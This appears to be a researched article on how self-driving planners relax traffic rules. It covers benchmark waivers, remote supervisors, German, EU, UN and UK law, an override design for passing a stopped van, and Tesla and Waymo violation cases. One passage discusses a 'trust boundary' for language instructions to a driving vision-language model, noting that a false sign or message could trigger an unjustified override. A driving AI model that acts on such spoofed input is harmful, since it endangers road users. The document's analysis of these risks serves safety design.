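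In 12,146 test scenes, collisions that the car caused fell from 181 to 115. The additional training accounted for 45 of the 66 avoided collisions, the corner-based camera features for 13, and a final adjustment of the language and driving networks for 8. Without the part of the training that preserved earlier safe behaviour, an intermediate version had fewer collisions overall (113 instead of 123), but more of them were in scenes that the original planner had handled safely (26 instead of 3).

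The team also substituted a larger car while keeping the original planner's trajectories, and the share of scenes with physical contact rose from 1.6% to 3.0%. An engineer can enter the new dimensions into an explicit clearance formula, but a network trained with one car body may need new data or at least new tests.

Neither planner enforces clearance or the road boundary on its output. *FeaXDrive2* still failed at least one of the tests for collision, drivable area and time to collision in 891 scenes, about 7%. *FeasibleFlow* has the higher total score, 90.1 against 88.8, because it does better on progress and on staying on the drivable surface. But its collision term of 97.9 means it caused a collision in at least 2.1% of scenes, more than twice the 0.9% of *FeaXDrive2*.

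A high NAVSIM score doesn't ensure good driving over longer distances. Xie and colleagues' planner scored 91.5 on NAVSIM but succeeded on only 42.7% of 220 simulated Bench2Drive routes, where its errors could accumulate.

### A waiver based on one human drive

The second version of NAVSIM adds more traffic rules. Four terms now multiply the score, covering collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights. Time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two measures of comfort go into the weighted average. Breaking a semantic rule by running a red light can therefore bring the score to zero, just as breaking a collision limit by hitting a pedestrian can.

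To allow for exceptions, the benchmark compares the planner with the human who drove the recorded scene. For each term $m$ it uses

$$m'=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the human scored }0\text{ on }m,\\ m(\text{planner}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the human driver passed the stopped van in the oncoming lane and scored zero for direction, the planner loses no points for driving there too. But if the human waited behind the van in an otherwise identical scene, a planner that safely drives Plan C can lose its whole score for the scene.

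The waiver is also all or nothing. If the human failed the direction term, a planner that stays in the oncoming lane for the full four seconds gets the same direction score as one that returns promptly. The waiver applies to the physical terms too, so if an error in the map or the recorded positions makes the human appear to have left the road or caused a collision, the planner can do the same without penalty.

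Waiving a penalty when the recorded human driver incurred it too is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark, since planners would otherwise lose points for manoeuvres that a sensible driver would make. The waiver is less suitable as a training signal because it excuses violations without identifying the reason for them. A designer who trains on the score could limit the waiver to direction, traffic lights and lane keeping, and require evidence of a blocked lane or an officer's signal before applying it. Collisions and driving off the road would then receive the full penalty even if the human driver did the same.

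## Who may relax a traffic rule, and on what conditions

NAVSIM scoring can excuse a planner's broken rule based on a recorded human drive. A car on the road has no such recording to rely on, so a person or system has to decide whether it may cross the solid line to pass the stopped van. Engineers can set a priority order before the drive, leave the choice to the learned planner, ask a vision-language model to interpret the scene, or refer the question to a remote operator.

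| Decider | Speed | Who answers for the decision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order fixed in advance | milliseconds | the engineers who wrote the order and anyone who approved it | applies the order to a case nobody foresaw |
| Learned planner | one planning cycle | the manufacturer, with no stated reason to examine | copies a common breach, or misses a rare good reason |
| Vision-language model | seconds for a large model | the manufacturer, with an explanation that may not match the cause | misreads the scene, or changes its answer with the wording |
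| Remote human | seconds to minutes | a named person and their employer | sees too little, replies late or approves out of habit |

A fixed order is quick to consult, and an auditor can read it before the car drives. Aptiv, nuTonomy's former owner, uses almost the same example as the blocked lane, in which a double-parked truck forces a detour across solid markings and common practice ranks above the road rule. But even with a fixed order, the car will pass a queue if the software mistakes a waiting van for a parked one.

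A learned planner outputs a trajectory, such as Plan C, in which the car waits for the oncoming car and then passes the van, without separately deciding whether to relax a traffic rule. After a crash, the manufacturer can show which trajectory the network produced, but not which rule it relaxed or why.

A remote human can notice that the van's driver has walked into a shop. But the remote human sees the road only through cameras and a radio link, and after approving many sound proposals may not check the next one closely.

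A car stopped behind the van in the blocked lane can wait ten seconds for an answer, but a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a child cannot. A designer can therefore let a fixed order handle emergencies and leave less urgent questions, such as whether to pass the van, to a person.

### Vision-language models and the trust boundary

A large vision-language model can recognise an officer's gesture or a school bus without a hand-written definition of either, but it is slow. Cheng and colleagues sent camera images to GPT-5-mini over the internet and waited a median of 2.9 seconds for each answer. A car at 15 m/s covers about 44 m in that time.

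Their system, LSRE, therefore uses a large model only during training. The model labels one frame in ten of a simulated drive as safe or unsafe, based on duties such as stopping for a school bus. A second network compresses the camera images into a short code and predicts how the code will change over the next five seconds. A small classifier then learns which codes are unsafe. Only the second network and the classifier run in the car.

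The tests covered emergency vehicles approaching from behind, construction zones and stopped school buses. For each, the researchers also built a variant that looked different and gave LSRE only ten training clips of it.

| | GPT-5-mini on every frame | LSRE |
|---|---|---|
| Frames judged correctly, familiar scenes | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Unsafe frames detected, familiar scenes | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Frames judged correctly, new variants | 84.8% | 81.3% |
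| Unsafe frames detected, new variants | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Median time per decision | 2,917 ms | 9.4 ms |

LSRE is about 300 times faster than GPT-5-mini and almost as accurate, but it raises more false alarms. In the familiar emergency-vehicle scenes, its scores imply that it flagged about a quarter of the safe frames, compared with under 2% for GPT-5-mini. Some of these may be early warnings, since LSRE reacted on average 1.5 seconds before the marked start of the event. In half an hour of ordinary simulated driving, it flagged 0.98% of frames, or about 18 seconds. Without a filter that ignores brief fluctuations, it flagged 8.29%.

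LSRE detects that the car is neglecting a duty. Cheng and colleagues leave the choice of response to future work, but the natural one is to slow down or stop, so a false alarm would usually delay the car. If a detector were instead used to relax a rule and wrongly reported a blocked lane, the car might cross into the oncoming lane for no reason. An error rate that is tolerable in a detector that adds a duty may therefore be far too high in one that removes a duty.

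A planner can also take instructions in language. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, added passenger-style instructions to the input of OpenEMMA, a planner built on a vision-language model. Annotators watched recorded drives and wrote what a passenger might have said to cause them. The instructions suppressed the planner's worst failures, in which its trajectory left the road. After the researchers removed about twenty such extreme scenes, the planned trajectory's average distance from the recorded drive was 2.88 m without instructions, 2.73 m with the best-worded instruction for each scene and 3.11 m with the worst-worded one. The average over all wordings was 2.93 m, slightly worse than with no instruction.

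Wording therefore mattered more than whether the planner received an instruction. The same team found a similar effect when it used an image-and-text model to detect roadworks. The score fell from 0.56 to 0.31 when the researchers replaced "road work ahead" with "construction zone" and changed the phrase describing a normal road.

Greer and colleagues argue that a real vehicle needs a *trust boundary*, a policy for when language may influence the driving and when the system must disregard it, with cautious fallbacks and calibrated thresholds. They suggest treating an instruction as a soft constraint that still has to satisfy the traffic rules, and checking it again as the scene changes. A passenger's "go round it" could then count in favour of Plan C but could not relax the rule against crossing the solid line.

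They did not build or test such a boundary. None of their instructions was unsafe or conflicted with a traffic rule, and the planner never had to recover from its own mistakes because the scenes came from recordings. Their prompt told the model to ignore unsafe requests, but the model itself had to judge which requests were unsafe. A firmer boundary would use separate code that accepts only a short list of messages, such as "stationary vehicle blocks lane", and checks each one against other sensor data. Otherwise, a false sign or message could prompt an unjustified override.

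### When breaking a rule is excusable

Giving someone the power to release a rule does not settle when they should use it. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, derive an answer from American law, in four principles:

- Principle 0: the car owes a strict duty of care to every road user, and may not breach the duty it owes to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
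- Principle 1: the car may set aside a provision of the traffic code to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. There must be no lawful way to avoid the collision, the car must predict greater harm from obeying, and the manoeuvre must not breach the duty of care to anyone else.
- Principle 2A: where a traffic rule is explicit and Principle 1 does not apply, the car obeys it.
- Principle 2B: where a rule calls for judgement, with words such as "practicable", the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving if the risk is reasonable.

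Principle 1 follows the *necessity defence*, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, the danger must be real and imminent, the defendant must not have caused it intentionally, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. D'Amato and colleagues reduce the weighing of harms to whether a collision occurs, because the car is already forbidden to put a third person at risk.

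They would have the car avoid an imminent collision even if the car itself had created the danger. The manufacturer might then lose the necessity defence, but the car should not hit a pedestrian to preserve it.

Whether the car behind the van may cross into the opposing lane depends on how the local code is worded. If the code prohibits crossing except to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat the van as an obstruction and cross when it is reasonably safe. D'Amato and colleagues give a double-parked vehicle as an example of this. The car needs no override in this case because the law already contains the exception. If the code prohibits crossing without exception, under Principle 2A the car must stay behind the van, since nobody faces an imminent collision.

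Aptiv would use the behaviour of a safe human driver as the standard. D'Amato and colleagues reply that common practice is no defence to breaking an explicit rule, and that a developer who thinks a rule is pointless should take it up with the regulator. If cars follow the code strictly, a legislature can change how they drive by changing the code. D'Amato and colleagues concede that strict compliance makes the cars less mobile. Their position is stronger in law, but it relies on regulators to respond. Until regulators do, every van on such a road can hold up an automated car and the traffic behind it.

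To put the principles into a planner, D'Amato and colleagues draw two boundaries around the car that bear on safety. The *duty-of-care envelope* is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user. The *collision envelope* lies at or near the car's body, with a small allowance for sensor error. When someone enters or is about to enter the outer envelope, the planner gives up as little as possible, in this order:

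1. It looks for a trajectory that keeps the full distance to everyone and obeys the code.
2. If there is none, it accepts less distance to the person or object that caused the hazard, but still obeys the code.
3. If a collision would still follow, it may break the code, provided that it keeps its distance from everyone else and can return to lawful driving, or reach a safe state, by the end of the trajectory.
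4. If that also fails, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact, without drawing anyone else in.

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and an approaching car is too close to stop. If the opposing lane is empty, the car swerves across the line. If another car is coming the other way, the first car brakes fully in its lane and hits the pedestrian.

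This protects the people in the oncoming car from a danger they had no part in. But it also rules out a swerve that would save the pedestrian and pass too close to the oncoming car without hitting it. A planner whose rulebook ranks plans by harm to people could choose that swerve. How many such swerves are ruled out depends on the size of the duty-of-care envelope. D'Amato and colleagues note that the distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety are considerably larger than the legal duty requires, so a designer who used them here would forbid evasive manoeuvres that the law allows.

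### German law on vehicles that can continue only by breaking a rule

Germany has written a procedure for relaxing traffic rules into statute. Its Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), covers vehicles that drive themselves in an approved area in sections 1d to 1g. The text as amended to November 2023 sets out these steps for a vehicle that could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law:

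1. The vehicle brings itself to a stop in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the *technical supervisor*, who must be a human being, and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. If the data are good enough to judge by and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic, the supervisor has to release it.
4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

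The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and put itself in the minimal-risk state. The supervisor can therefore let the vehicle cross the solid line in Plan C, but cannot make it carry out Plan B, in which it passes the oncoming car with too little room. This is close to the division between fixed physical limits and relaxable traffic rules, although the Act gives no clearance in metres, so the manufacturer has to decide how small a clearance would endanger people.

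The procedure suits a blocked lane because the car has already stopped, but it does not help in an emergency, such as a child running into the road. For such cases, section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh people by personal characteristics. The procedure also depends on the radio link, and a vehicle that loses it has to stop.

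Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres, the commands sent to the vehicle, and its position, speed and acceleration. It does not list which rule the vehicle broke or why. Sections 1d to 1g also do not state that a release makes the breach lawful, which matters to a supervisor who may be held responsible for it. A 2026 paper by the research service of the Bundestag discusses the technical supervisor as a new liable party.

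### The European Union, the United Nations and Britain

EU law gives the remote human a similar role but no express power to relax a rule. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. The driving system must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, so national law determines whether Plan C is allowed. A *remote intervention operator* may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive the vehicle.

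One provision lets a vehicle leave its stopped state after a minimal-risk manoeuvre only when its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. If the van was the cause and is still there, the car must stay stopped under a literal reading. A designer can avoid this by treating the wait behind the van as ordinary driving.

The regulation also requires a log of requests to the remote operator, the operator's replies and other events, including the start and end of an "intentional lane crossing", with the reason where appropriate. However, the system has to store a lane crossing only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an aborted lane change or a trigger of the crash recorder follows within 30 seconds. If Plan C goes smoothly, the log need not include the crossing. Regulators would then learn about overrides mainly from the ones that went wrong, and could not calculate what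 share of overrides go wrong.

The EU scheme still limits most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers, but only for automated valet parking.

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of two instruments, as the motoring federation FIA confirmed in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. One is a UN Regulation for approving vehicles, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulations. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which requires a safety management system, a documented safety case and monitoring after vehicles go on sale.

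According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads that their vehicles follow traffic rules. The vehicles must also drive at least as well as a competent human. These requirements can conflict at the stopped van, where a competent human might cross the line to pass it.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because new UN Regulations normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries. On that timetable, the regulation was not yet in force in early October 2026.

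Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" to qualify as self-driving. The Act defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the test allows some breaches but doesn't specify which ones are justified. Ministers must also publish safety principles intended to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer overall.

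Those principles could settle whether a car may cross a line to pass a van. The Law Commissions raised similar questions in 2018, asking whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement or exceed the speed limit. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and says it aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, the company that gets a vehicle authorised answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A British car could therefore carry out Plan C without a remote human approving it, but the company would have to justify a pattern of such crossings.

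### An override for Plan C, step by step

These laws leave the engineering details to manufacturers. For the car behind the van, a complete override could look like this, with illustrative values:

| Part of the override | Setting for Plan C |
|---|---|
| Triggering facts | The van has not moved for 30 seconds, no queue is visible ahead of it, and the lane is too narrow to pass |
| Rule released | Only the ban on crossing this solid line |
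| Extent in space | From 10 m behind the van to 10 m beyond it |
| Extent in time | The car must start to cross within 20 seconds of the release |
| Check against physical limits | Enough clear road for the whole pass, and a safe way to stop or finish at every moment |
| Log entry | The facts and sensor data, the rule, who released it, the result of the check, and the times of crossing and return |
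| Return to normal | The ban applies again once the whole car is back in its lane |

The facts that trigger a relaxation should come from more than one source, because lidar can show that the van is stationary but not that it is parked. In Germany, the supervisor would use the data the car sends to judge whether the van is parked. Elsewhere, the designer has to decide whether a detector is reliable enough or a person must confirm it.

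A narrow release keeps the other rules in force. The car must still obey the speed limit and give way to oncoming traffic while it is over the line. The planner also gets no access to the clearance setting, so it cannot reduce the required distance to the oncoming car.

The same facts justify relaxing the rule against crossing the line in both Plan B and Plan C, so the physical check separates them. Suppose the car passes at 5 m/s and spends 4 seconds over the line, covering 20 m. An oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 60 m in that time, so the two would meet if they started 80 m apart. A two-second reserve adds 30 m. The car may therefore begin only if it can see 110 m of clear road. Plan B fails this test because the oncoming car is too close. Plan C passes once that car has gone by, unless another follows or the van hides part of the 110 m.

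The car has to repeat the check in every planning cycle, since a release that was sound ten seconds ago may no longer be. If the van starts to move before the car crosses, the conditions for the release no longer hold and the car stays in its lane. If the van moves while the car is beside it, the planner has to choose between finishing the pass and dropping back, depending on which keeps the car within the physical limits.

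For the same reason, the time limit applies only to starting the manoeuvre. If the ban on crossing took effect again while the car was in the oncoming lane, a strict optimiser might find no permitted trajectory and trigger the fallback, leaving the car stationary in front of oncoming traffic.

The log should include refused requests and uneventful passes as well as failures. An engineer can then check how often the van turned out to be in a queue, or how often a supervisor approved a manoeuvre after looking for only a second.

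### Tesla's rolling stops

An automated car may break a traffic rule because somebody designed it to override the rule, or because it failed to recognise that the rule applied. A manufacturer can remove a designed override by changing a setting, but fixing a recognition failure requires better detection and new tests.

Tesla designed its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta software to let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (about 2.5 m/s). The car could do this only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. In early 2022 the company filed a recall report, number 22V-037, with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for 53,822 vehicles with the software.

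This resembles a carefully specified override in that it had triggering facts, released a single rule and was limited in extent. But saving a second or two was not a good reason to release the rule, and no legislature or regulator had approved the trade. The case is simple under the principles of D'Amato and colleagues because the rule is explicit and no collision was imminent.

Tesla's rolling stops were probably within the car's physical limits. From 2.5 m/s, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 2 m. But the feature relied on the car's sensors to establish that the intersection was empty, and a full stop gives the car and other road users more time to correct a mistake. Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, and resolved the case by disabling it with a software update.

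### Red lights, wrong lanes and school buses

NHTSA's later investigation of Tesla is harder to classify. In October 2025 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million vehicles with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations, some involving crashes and injuries. In some reports, cars drove through red lights, sometimes after first stopping for them. In others, cars entered the opposing lane or turned the wrong way onto a road.

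Some complainants said that the car had not displayed the correct state of the traffic light, which suggests that it failed to recognize the signal. Where the car did register the red light and drove on anyway, the cause must be in the planner. If the planner learned to run red lights from human drivers, there is no setting to switch off that would prevent it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what the system detected, which rules it treated as active and whether anything had relaxed them.

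By December 2025, NHTSA had counted at least 80 violations and asked Tesla for data, but it had not found a defect. A preliminary evaluation can end without action or lead to a deeper engineering analysis, which is the usual step before the agency seeks a recall.

Waymo's vehicles broke a rule that the company had not meant to relax. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo vehicle driving around a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The vehicle had stopped at first. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position.

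The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases from that school year. In one, a vehicle drove past while a child who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software changes meant to solve the problem.

Several of the vehicles slowed or stopped before they passed the bus, so detecting it may not have been the main problem. The software may have misjudged when the duty to wait ended. Whatever the cause, a car that resumes too early beside a school bus makes the same kind of error as one whose override lasts too long, because both are wrong about when a rule applies. LSRE might not prevent this error, since it missed about 7% of the unsafe frames in its school-bus tests.

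In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct the software. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation of the Austin cases in January 2026.
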